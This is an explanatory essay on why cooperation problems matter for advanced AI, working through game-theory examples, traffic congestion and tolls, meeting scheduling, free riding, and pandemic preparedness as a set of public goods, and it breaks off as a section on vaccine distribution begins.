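# Why cooperation problems matter for advanced AI

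## What is a cooperation problem, and why was it put to AI researchers?

A cooperation problem arises when several parties could all be better off by acting jointly but cannot easily do so. Neighbours who would all like a cleaner stairwell can face one, and so can governments that would all gain from earlier warning of an epidemic. Biologists, economists and political scientists have worked on such problems for decades, often using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) called on AI researchers to take up these problems as a field of their own. They argued that machines are taking a growing part in social life, so the people who build them should give them the abilities needed for cooperation.

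A cooperation problem requires both a possible Pareto improvement and an obstacle to achieving it. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Two people carrying a sofa through an open door gain by acting jointly, but nothing stops them from doing so, so this is hardly a cooperation problem.

### From shared interests to pure conflict

Dafoe and colleagues arrange situations by how far the parties' interests agree. One extreme is pure common interest, where whatever raises one party's payoff (a number for how much that party values an outcome) also raises everyone else's. The other is pure conflict, where one party's gain always comes with another's loss, as in chess. Game theorists call such games zero-sum because, with suitable units, the payoffs always add up to zero. Everything in between is mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests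 partly agree and partly conflict.

Cooperation is impossible only when the parties' interests are completely opposed, which is rarer than everyday talk of "zero-sum" suggests. Payoffs have to count everything a party cares about, and the essay *zero sum is a misnomer* points out that by this measure a pure transfer of money or power is often far from zero-sum. When a burglar breaks an expensive window to take a cheap radio, a bargain was possible, at least in theory, because the owner would rather have left the door open. Adding a third player also usually ends pure conflict, since two of the three can gain by joining against the other.

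### Four small games

Game theorists work out what self-interested players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Such an equilibrium is stable, but not necessarily good.

Two drivers approaching each other on an unmarked road must each choose which side to keep to. The university teaching page *Review of Strategic Situations* lists a game like this, in which each player gets 3 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, both keeping right is another, and neither driver cares which. In a third, worse equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin. Neither can do better by switching, but they collide half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5. The game is a coordination problem, a cooperation problem in which interests agree and the difficulty is settling on the same plan. Nobody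 has a reason to lie or to go back on an agreement, so one clear signal or a well-known custom solves it.

The stag hunt, which goes back to a story in Rousseau, adds risk. Two hunters can take a stag together, or each can settle for a hare. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs, with hunter A's first in each cell:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
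| A hunts hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and the hunters agree that hunting stag together is better. But a hunter who goes for the stag alone loses 1.2. If p is the chance that the other comes along, hunting stag is worthwhile only when p − 1.2(1 − p) is above zero, so p must be above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. A hunter who thinks the odds are even will hunt hare. If both reason this way, each forgoes a payoff of 1, even though neither is greedy or stupid.

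In the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, trust alone is no longer enough. Each player either cooperates with the other or defects:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium leaves them with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Talking beforehand does not help much. If they promise each other to cooperate, each still gains 2 by breaking the promise if the other keeps it, and each knows this about the other. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party will later gain by breaking it and the others know this.

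Players can have a reason to cooperate if they may meet again. Suppose each responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round. A player who defects gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later one (1 instead of 3). Cooperation is then an equilibrium as long as the players can expect at least one more round on average, which is true when the chance of another meeting is always at least one half. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the players may still end up defecting.

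The public goods game extends the same problem to a group. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of how much each contributed. Each token contributed therefore returns 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it, a net loss of 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 tokens in total.

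| | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give everything | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three give, one does not | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One gives, three do not | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 | 80 |

Whatever the others do, a player ends up with 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by giving them all (44 against 32 if the others give, 20 against 8 if they do not). So the only equilibrium is the bottom row, where every player has 12 fewer tokens than if everyone had given. The pot is a public good, something that benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not contribute to it. The player who ends up with 44 is free riding, which means enjoying the good without contributing. By keeping their tokens, the free rider gains 12 and leaves each of the three givers with 8 fewer.

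The Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game are both social dilemmas, where each party does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. The two drivers and the two hunters don't face this temptation, so their problems need different remedies. Dafoe and colleagues sort the remedies into four cooperative capabilities: understanding the other parties, communicating with them, making commitments others can rely on, and building institutions, meaning the norms, rules or authorities that shape what members of a group do.

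### The argument in steps

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the argument in only a few lines of its abstract. The conclusion also depends on two further steps, numbered 4 and 5 here.

1. Cooperation problems are everywhere and they matter, from driving and scheduling meetings to peace, commerce and pandemic preparedness.
2. The success of the human species arguably rests on its ability to cooperate.
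3. Machines powered by AI are playing an ever greater role in people's lives.
4. Machines will not acquire cooperative capabilities simply as a by-product of other AI research.
5. Better cooperative capabilities do more good than harm overall.

Conclusion: AI researchers should equip machines with the capabilities to cooperate and to help others cooperate.

Premise 1 holds only if, in each case, the parties are missing an outcome they would all prefer because of an obstacle like those in the games. A country that runs out of masks because an official lost the order form has a management problem rather than a cooperation problem. For one research field to serve both drivers and governments, their failures must also be similar enough that a remedy for one can help with the other.

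Premise 2 is true only if cooperation accounts for achievements that individual cleverness could not have produced. Dafoe and colleagues qualify it with "arguably" in the abstract, but in the introduction they state without qualification that civilisation and human success depend on cooperation. The argument depends on premise 2 less than its prominent placement suggests. The premise conveys how much is at stake, but even if it were false, widespread cooperation problems and the spread of machines would still give a reason to act.

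For the argument to work, premise 3 must mean that people use more machines whose actions affect several parties with different interests. It is plainly true that people use more AI, but that is not enough. A program that reads X-rays could spread to every hospital without dealing with another party, whereas an AI agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal, often on someone's behalf) that negotiates delivery dates for a shop has to deal with other parties regularly.

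The argument depends most on premise 4. If general progress in AI also produced cooperation, or if it were enough for each system to pursue what its owner intends, no separate effort would be needed. Dafoe and colleagues are most cautious about premise 5. They hypothesize that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare, but concede that the same competence can be used to exclude outsiders or to coerce. The premise is true only if those who cooperate gain more than those they leave out lose.

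### How the argument reached AI researchers

The first public version was *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), a call for papers for a workshop on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The nine organisers included Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The call contains premises 1 to 3 in nearly the same words as the paper, but it uses cooperative "skills" where the paper uses "capabilities", a wider word that also covers hardware and institutions. The paper had been in draft since August 2019, and its public version is dated 15 December 2020, three days after the workshop.

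A shorter statement for a general scientific audience followed in May 2021. In *Cooperative AI: Machines Must Learn to Find Common Ground*, a comment in *Nature*, Dafoe and five co-authors wrote that self-driving vehicles were increasingly good at handling the natural world but still novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. The comment also made premise 4 explicit. The co-authors thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of research on other kinds of AI, according to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (Cheriton School of Computer Science, 2021). On its web page *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe worked, credits the paper of the same name with the creation of a $15 million foundation for the subject.

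### The complaint about zero-sum games

The argument grew out of a complaint about what AI researchers had been studying. The famous successes of game-playing AI, in backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all came in games of pure conflict, and a machine that plays only such games has no occasion to learn how to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues see a good technical reason for the focus on these games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who guards against the worst case is also playing a Nash equilibrium strategy. A computer can find that strategy efficiently, and it guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. These properties mostly don't hold outside zero-sum games.

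Dafoe and colleagues use a taxonomy popularised by David Robinson and David Goforth to show that pure conflict is rare among possible games. The taxonomy covers the simplest games, in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst without ties. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the labels on a player's two options doesn't change the game, so dividing by the four ways to label the options leaves 144 distinct games. Dafoe and colleagues observe that the players have some interest in common in the overwhelming majority of these games.

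The observation is correct, and simple counting makes it exact. In 6 of the 144 games the rankings are exactly opposed, in 6 they are identical, and the remaining 132 are mixed. But some common interest is a much weaker condition than a cooperation problem. Sorting the same 144 games by what self-interested players would do, leaving random choices aside, gives a different picture:

| Equilibria of the game | Number of games |
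|---|---|
| One, and no other outcome is better for both players | 101 |
| One, and another outcome is better for both (the Prisoner's Dilemma and six lopsided relatives) | 7 |
| Two, and both players prefer the same one (stag hunts) | 9 |
| Two, and each player prefers a different one | 9 |
| None | 18 |

In about seven games out of ten, then, players who look only to themselves arrive at an outcome that no other outcome beats for both of them, though one might still gladly pay the other to do something else. The taxonomy supports the claim that cooperation is nearly always possible in principle. It gives much less support to premise 1, which is about cooperation failing. Nor do counts of game types reveal how often each type comes up in life; that pure conflict is rare in the real world is something Dafoe and colleagues say they believe, without a measurement. (The drivers' game is not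 among the 144 at all, because it contains ties.)

AI researchers have since turned the taxonomy into a test. *TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can name the equilibria of all 144 games. Among the 2024 and early 2025 models tested, Qwen3-32B was exactly right in 99 per cent of attempts on the plain numerical versions. GPT-4o was exactly right in 52 per cent when it answered directly and 80 per cent when it first reasoned step by step. The correct answer for the Prisoner's Dilemma in this test is that both players defect, so a high score is evidence of strategic competence but only weak evidence about willingness to cooperate.

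Dafoe and colleagues also counted citations to support their argument. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent topics into common interest, mixed motives and conflict, then looked at which kinds each field cited. Around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and in reinforcement learning (the branch in which a system learns by trial and reward) were to work on conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

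That is a real difference, between two and a half and seven and a half times as much attention. But it is a difference between fields, and even in machine learning at least 85 per cent of these citations did not go to work on conflict. Dafoe and colleagues reasonably call their sorting a "rough proxy". A keyword like "chess" picks out papers that mention the game, and a paper that uses chess to try out a learning method may have little to do with conflict.

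AI researchers had also studied the rest of the range. Sarit Kraus, one of the workshop's organisers, had argued for studying mixed-motive cooperation as early as 1997. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) used a complete set of 78 games as its benchmark. These are the same 144 games, with those that differ only in which player is which counted as one. In 57 of the 78, the players disagree about the best outcome. By 2020 reinforcement-learning researchers were also moving towards cooperative games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, but the players in those games share a single score, so no one gains from deceiving a partner or breaking a promise. Trust and commitment become difficult only when motives are mixed, so Dafoe and colleagues wanted more work on mixed-motive games as well as on games of common interest.

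## Why do people fail to cooperate on the road, over meetings and at work?

Dafoe and colleagues begin their case for premise 1, that cooperation problems are everywhere, with driving on highways, scheduling meetings and working together. They discuss only driving in any detail. Traffic is also a good place to look for the kind of obstacle premise 1 requires, because economists and mathematicians have modelled it for a century and physicists have reproduced it on test tracks.

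### How a new road can slow everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can lengthen every driver's journey. Suppose 4,000 drivers go from the same suburb to the same city centre, through either town A or town B. The roads from the suburb to A and from B to the centre are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 cars that use it. The roads from the suburb to B and from A to the centre are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. Each route has one narrow and one wide road, so the drivers split evenly and every journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

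Then the city opens a link from A to B, so short that crossing it takes no time. The narrow road to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, so nobody has a reason to spend 45 minutes on the wide road to B. The same reasoning applies to the second half of the trip. Every driver therefore takes the first narrow road, the link and the second narrow road, for 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to one of the old routes needs 85 minutes.

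Each of the 4,000 drivers would save 15 minutes if they all ignored the link. But a driver who broke an agreement to ignore it would arrive in about 40 minutes instead of 65, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma with 4,000 players.

The price of anarchy measures how bad such an outcome is by dividing the average travel time in the worst equilibrium by the lowest average a planner could arrange. Here, a planner would send 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes. The 500 would need 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. The equilibrium average is 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

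Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a navigation app could find a joint plan that improves on uncoordinated driving while keeping it in each driver's interest to take part. In this network the plan is easy to compute, and everyone has a shorter trip under it than in the 80-minute jam. The difficulty is keeping it in each driver's interest to follow the plan, because a driver sent on a 67.5-minute route could save more than 20 minutes by overriding the app and crossing the link.

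Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that the price of anarchy cannot exceed 4/3 when the delay on each road increases linearly with the number of cars. Real delays rise more steeply as a road fills, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to cities. Still, when Youn, Gastner and Jeong simulated the street networks of Boston, London and New York in *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2008), the largest excess delay they found was about 30 per cent.

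### What a toll changes

If drivers know the map and still end up in a jam, someone has to change their incentives. The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. In one version, 1,000 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow road that takes 0.06 minutes for each car on it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the trip takes 60 minutes. If half of them took the wide road, the other half would get through in 30 minutes, and the average would fall to 45.

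Now put a toll on the narrow road that drivers regard as equivalent to 30 minutes of their time. With 500 cars on it, the narrow road costs 30 minutes plus the toll, the same as 60 minutes on the wide road, and nobody wants to switch. The traffic is now as good as it can be. But no driver is any better off, because those who save 30 minutes pay for them in full. The entire gain sits in the toll revenue, and the drivers share in it only if the authority spends the money on something they value. (In practice people value their time differently, so some gain at once and others lose.)

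This helps explain why a charge that shortens journeys can be so unpopular. New York introduced the first such charge in the United States on 5 January 2025. Most vehicles entering Manhattan south of Central Park pay a toll, generally about $9, which funds public transport. According to the Associated Press' *New York's congestion toll into Manhattan upheld by a federal judge* (2026), the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the transit system, credits the toll with about 27 million fewer vehicles, 22 per cent less air pollution and 23 per cent faster commutes for those who still drive. CBS News' *Trump administration appeals NYC congestion pricing ruling that kept toll in place* puts revenue at more than $550 million. These figures come from the toll's operator and its political backers, so they deserve some caution until outsiders have separated the toll's effects from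 those of other changes in the city.

The toll has faced legal challenges since it began. Governor Kathy Hochul had paused the scheme in 2024, shortly before its planned start, and brought it back after the November election at $9 instead of $15. In February 2025 the federal Department of Transportation withdrew its approval. A federal judge, Lewis Liman, ruled on 3 March 2026 that the withdrawal was unlawful, but he did not issue a permanent injunction, so the government can still try other routes (Land Line, *Court shuts down Trump's bid to end NYC congestion pricing*, 2026). The department has appealed.

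In July the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected a separate challenge to New York City's congestion toll by two suburban counties (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). The counties had called the toll discriminatory and a restriction on the right to travel (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). New York's transport agencies have also asked the court to reject the federal effort to end the toll, arguing that Washington cannot drop a cooperative agreement without justification (Law360, *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*). So an institution that solves one cooperation problem can depend on an agreement between governments that one of them may later want to break.

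### Jams without an obstacle

Some jams form even when drivers have no choice of route. Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and his colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, with no junctions or roadworks, and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. The traffic flowed freely at first. The Institute of Physics' announcement *An accident?* (2008) describes how small differences in speed then built up. Each driver braked a little for the car in front, and the braking travelled backwards round the circle until cars briefly stood still, though there had been no accident.

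The same group repeated the experiment inside a baseball stadium, on a 314-metre circle with between 10 and 40 cars. In Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, 25 cars ran smoothly and jams appeared with 28 or more. In one session the cluster of stopped cars drifted backwards at about 20 km/h, much as clusters do on real expressways. On the first day, however, the drivers were extremely cautious, and the variation in speed did not grow even with 35 or 40 cars. Tadaki and colleagues left that day's main sessions out of their estimate of the critical density, but those sessions are relevant to cooperation because they suggest that the way people drive matters as well as the number of cars.

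Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether changing one driver's behaviour would be enough to smooth out the traffic. They put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle, waited for a wave to appear, and then had one car hold the average speed of the traffic instead of chasing the car ahead. The gap in front of it grows when the car ahead speeds up and shrinks when that car brakes. The controlled car covers the same distance in the same time, but the cars behind it no longer have stop-and-go driving to copy. In two of the three runs, an observer outside the car supplied the target speed.

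| Who controlled the one car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, given a target speed | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained human, given a target speed | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| Computer, estimating the speed itself | −55% | −28% | −74% | −3% |

These are best cases, because each row compares the period when the wave first ran with the most successful period of control. The results also depended on the target speed. At 7.5 metres per second the first computer nearly eliminated the wave, but at 8 the car was faster than the traffic around it and the wave came back. The researchers had also told the other drivers to emphasise catching up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth the wave by accident. That instruction probably made the waves worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the Japanese drivers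 in the stadium had only been asked to drive safely in their own manner at about 30 km/h, and they produced jams too.

Cooperation is harder on a motorway than on a circle because other drivers can change lanes, so a driver who leaves a gap may lose it to somebody else. Dafoe and colleagues describe a related commitment problem, in which a driver would let another car cross the lane if its driver could promise not to stay there.

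In November 2022 researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville with 100 specially equipped cars. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes the design, in which a central planner sends target speeds over the mobile network and each car's controller carries them out. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, followed one of the 100 cars through one wave in the morning rush hour. Among the cars up to 400 metres behind it in the same lane, the variance of speed was 52 per cent lower than among the cars in front. The oscillations returned after about 600 metres. Hayat and colleagues write in their introduction that the variance halved over 1.4 kilometres behind the car, but in their detailed results it was 5 per cent higher over that distance. The trial is good evidence that the effect exists in real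 traffic, but it is hard to say from one car and one wave how much a fleet would achieve.

Automation does not help by itself either. In Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, a line of 25 human drivers absorbed small disturbances, while a simulated line of cars on commercial cruise control amplified them into waves.

### The meeting that nobody holds

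Scheduling a meeting is often a coordination problem. It becomes harder when people have preferences that others can't see and an incentive to misstate them.

Suppose Ana and Ben answer a poll offering Monday and Tuesday. The organiser picks a day they both tick, or tosses a coin if they both tick both days. Ana can make either day, but Monday is worth 3 to her and Tuesday only 1. Not meeting is worth 0. Ben can certainly make Tuesday, and Ana thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he can also make Monday. He values a meeting at 2 on any day he can make, so he ticks every day he can make.

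| Ana ticks | Ana gets, if Ben can make both days | Ana gets, if Ben can make only Tuesday | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both days | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Monday only | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |

Ana does better by hiding that she is free on Tuesday. In four cases out of ten, they then don't meet at all, although Tuesday would have suited them both. Her trick raises her average by 0.2 and lowers Ben's by 0.8. In a real office, somebody would probably send a second poll, and the meeting would be delayed by a few days rather than lost. But if Ana expects a second poll, she has even less reason to be honest in the first.

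A better-designed poll can't fully remove the temptation to misreport. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a fixed rule uses people's rankings to choose among three or more options, any of which can win, then either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. The theorem assumes that people may hold any ranking and that no money changes hands, so it doesn't mean that scheduling usually fails. Colleagues who like each other and meet every week have plenty of reasons to mark every time they can make.

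### Free riding in teams

Joint work resembles a public goods game in which people contribute effort instead of tokens. Suppose an extra hour of work earns a team £60, shared equally, and the person who works it values the lost leisure at £20. A self-interested person would work the hour alone, for £60, or in a pair, for £30. In a team of three, the share is £20, so they would be indifferent. In a team of four, the share is only £15, so they would go home, even though the hour would have earned the team three times what it cost.

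The arithmetic predicts that people will do less as the group grows, but a fall in output per person could also come from poor coordination. Six people pulling on a rope may all try hard but pull at slightly different moments. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) separated the two explanations in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. They asked students to shout as loudly as they could, alone, in pairs and in groups of six. The students wore blindfolds and headphones that played loud noise, so they could not tell who else was shouting. In some trials, a student shouted alone while believing that one or five others were joining in. Any drop in volume in those trials had to come from reduced effort, because there was no one to coordinate with.

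Real pairs made 66 per cent of the noise their members could make alone, and real groups of six made only 36 per cent. Students who believed they were in a pair, but were in fact shouting alone, reached 82 per cent of their solo level, and those who believed they were in a group of six reached 74 per cent. So people tried less when they thought they were in a group, and somewhat less still when they thought the group was larger. But in the groups of six, reduced effort accounted for only 26 of the 64 percentage points lost. The rest came from poor coordination, including the way sounds interfere with one another. Measuring only the real groups would therefore have led to a large overestimate of free riding.

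The experiment tests something close to free riding rather than the £60 example itself, because shouting in a laboratory is an unusual kind of work and the students had no bonus to share. But it measures effort directly, which is a great strength. In a 1981 follow-up, the same psychologists led students to believe that microphones could pick out each person's shout even in a group, and the drop in effort disappeared.

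### How much is lost, and would better information help?

In each of these cases, people weigh their own gains and losses, but much of the effect of their choices falls on others. Economists call such an effect an externality. In Braess's jam, a driver who takes a narrow road spends 40 minutes on it and adds a hundredth of a minute to the journeys of nearly 4,000 other people, or about 40 minutes in total. When one worker in the team of four leaves an hour early, that worker is £5 better off and the other three lose £45 between them.

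The losses researchers have measured are not trivial. In the first run by Stern and colleagues, the cars burned 18.8 litres per 100 kilometres before the wave formed and 24.6 afterwards, nearly a third more. The worst excess travel time in the simulated cities was close to that, and the students' effort fell by about a quarter. But these figures come from crowded roads and contrived tasks, so they are weak evidence about an average day. National estimates of the cost of congestion don't measure these losses well either, because they usually compare busy roads with empty ones and so include delays that cooperation would not remove. On any one day, a person mostly loses a few minutes or a little petrol, but these losses add up because they affect so many people so often.

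Better information would help the meeting most. If Ana could see Ben's calendar, she would ask for Monday when he was free and accept Tuesday when he was not, and both would be better off than with her trick. This works only if the calendar is accurate, and people block out mornings they would just like to keep free.

Giving drivers better information can do much to reduce phantom jams. A human driver following a target speed halved the variation in speed, although he was one of the researchers, had practised at length and was trying to help. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) proposes giving ordinary drivers target speeds through variable speed signs, and assumes that a substantial share of them would comply.

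More information doesn't help the drivers in Braess's network, because they already know everything. An app that shows them the fastest route may even lead them to the 80-minute equilibrium sooner. They need a toll, a closed road or some other way to bind themselves. Information can help teams. Showing who did what was enough to restore the students' effort, but in a workplace it helps only if colleagues or managers care about what they see and can reward or penalise it.

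## Why is the world poorly prepared for pandemics when everyone would gain from preparing?

Dafoe and colleagues name pandemic preparedness among the global problems that need cooperation, and COVID-19 shows how large the losses can be. The commonly cited toll of at least seven million deaths, repeated in e15's *Vakcíny jen pro bohaté*, counts only deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund expected the pandemic to cost the world $13.8 trillion in output through 2024.

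The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparing for pandemics would cost about $31 billion a year. Using four centuries of epidemic records, Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has about a 2 per cent chance of starting in any given year. If such a pandemic does $13.8 trillion of economic damage, the expected damage is $276 billion a year. Preparation would therefore pay for itself if it prevented about a ninth of that damage, even without counting the lives saved. This calculation is rough, but the margin is wide enough that even large errors would not change the conclusion. The world as a whole would gain, but each government compares what it pays with what its own country gets back.

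### Four kinds of public good

Pandemic preparedness consists of several public goods, which fail for different reasons. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a flat, round island where each citizen builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the height of that wall determines how well everyone is protected. For other public goods, only the best contribution matters. When several missile batteries defend a city, for example, only one needs to hit the incoming missile. The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies these distinctions to global problems and adds goods that countries supply by refraining from an action.

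| Kind of good | What everyone gets depends on | Example | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | the most successful contributor | inventing a vaccine | no rich country fears the disease |
| Weakest link | the least successful contributor | eradicating a disease | one country can't or won't do its part |
| Summed effort | all contributions added together | disease surveillance | free riding |
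| Mutual restraint | everyone holding back | no export bans | each country gains by breaking ranks |

A vaccine has to be invented only once, and a rich country that is frightened enough will pay for that by itself. In 2020 the United States spent more than $10 billion on Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines. It needed no treaty because the gain to Americans alone exceeded the cost.

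Vaccines for diseases that mostly threaten the poor can take many years to develop. Canadian government scientists had an Ebola vaccine that protected monkeys by 2005, but it reached a large human trial only in 2015, during a West African epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people. That vaccine works against the Zaire species of Ebola, but the 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which allAfrica's *CPHIA 2026 Closes in Addis Ababa* (2026) mentions, is of a rarer species, Bundibugyo.

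### Ten countries and a surveillance unit

Suppose each of ten countries can fund a unit that watches for new diseases. A unit costs 5 and gives every country, including its funder, a benefit of 1. Each unit therefore creates a total benefit of 10 for a cost of 5, but the country that pays for it is 4 worse off.

| Countries that fund a unit | Each funder's net gain | Each non-funder's gain | Total |
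|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | – | 50 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 45 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| 1 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A country gains 4 by not funding its unit, whatever the others do. So no country funds one on its own, and the world ends up in the bottom row. This is the public goods game again, with governments as the players and no organiser who can change the rules.

A treaty can help, but perhaps only partly. Suppose the countries agree that the scheme lapses unless at least six of them pay. If exactly six sign, a member that leaves ends the scheme and gets 0 instead of 1, so it stays. An outsider gets 6 without paying and would get only 2 by joining, so it stays out. The result is stable, but the countries gain a total of only 30 out of a possible 50.

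A threshold of ten would give each country a reason to sign only if it believed that a single refusal would leave everyone with nothing. It has no reason to believe this, because the other nine would still gain 4 each by going ahead without it. At a threshold of six, the threat is credible because the five countries left after a refusal would only break even. Barrett developed this reasoning for environmental treaties and found that an agreement that nobody has to police often attracts few members or achieves little.

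One large country can also solve the problem by itself. If a unit is worth 6 to that country rather than 1, it will pay, and the other nine can benefit without paying. For a long time the United States came fairly close to filling this role in global health, but relying on one country makes the system vulnerable to a change in US policy.

### The price of reporting early

Reporting an outbreak poses a similar problem, except that the reporting country loses trade and tourism. South African scientists announced the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 25 November 2021. The next day Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in sequencing genomes. Dutch officials then found omicron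 in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before the announcement. Britain dropped its restrictions in mid-December, when the variant was already spreading there.

The International Health Regulations, a set of binding rules, are supposed to prevent this. Governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may become an international emergency, and other governments must avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade. Member states revised the rules in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. According to E-International Relations' *Disease Surveillance in the Post-COVID-19 Era* (2025), the revision rested on a new norm that states have a duty to their own citizens and to other countries to watch for disease. But the WHO cannot fine a country for failing to report an outbreak or for closing its border to a country that reported one.

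It is hard to know how often fear of such bans delays a report, because nobody records the warnings that never went out. South Africa did report quickly. Pressure to keep quiet can also come from inside a country. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai published the first full genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and officials ordered his laboratory to close for "rectification" the next day. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), David Reddy, who heads the international association of drug manufacturers, credits the early release in part for the speed of the vaccines.

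### Eradication and the weakest link

Now suppose the same ten countries try to eradicate a disease. Each country's campaign costs it 3. Eradication is worth 8 to each country, but it succeeds only if all ten take part, because otherwise the disease spreads back from any country that didn't.

If all ten countries take part, each gains 5. A country that dropped out would save 3 but lose the benefit of 8, so none has a reason to free ride. If no country takes part, each gets 0, and a country that started alone would lose 3. Full effort and no effort are therefore both equilibria, as in the stag hunt.

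Cooperation is difficult because each country needs to be confident that the others will take part. Taking part is worthwhile if the chance that all nine others will do so is above 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. If the nine decide independently, each has to be about 90 per cent likely to take part, because 0.9 to the power of nine is about 0.39. With 190 countries, each would have to be about 99.5 per cent likely.

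Money can fix some weak links. If one country cannot afford its campaign, the other nine stand to lose 45 units between them. They can cover its cost of 3 units by paying a third of a unit each, so it is in their own interest to do so.

The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958, and the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, agreed a year later but provided very little money. In 1966 the Assembly approved a special budget by only two votes. The disease was then still endemic in about 30 countries and infected more than 10 million people a year. Despite the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both supplied vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in 1980 the Assembly declared smallpox eradicated.

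The intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid around two thirds. It saved the world more than $1 billion a year. Rich countries that had already eliminated the disease also gained, because they could stop vaccinating their people against its return.

Smallpox was also unusually well suited to eradication. It had no animal host, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and the freeze-dried vaccine survived in the heat. Health workers could find each patient and vaccinate the people nearby. Polio has been much harder, partly because most infected people have no symptoms. Governments and charities have cut polio cases by more than 99 per cent since 1988, yet the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. When several states in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination in 2003 over rumours about its safety, the virus spread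 from there to about 20 countries that had been free of it.

### Who got the vaccine

Everyone can use the knowledge of how to make a vaccine, but only one person can use each dose, and in 2021 governments competed for doses.

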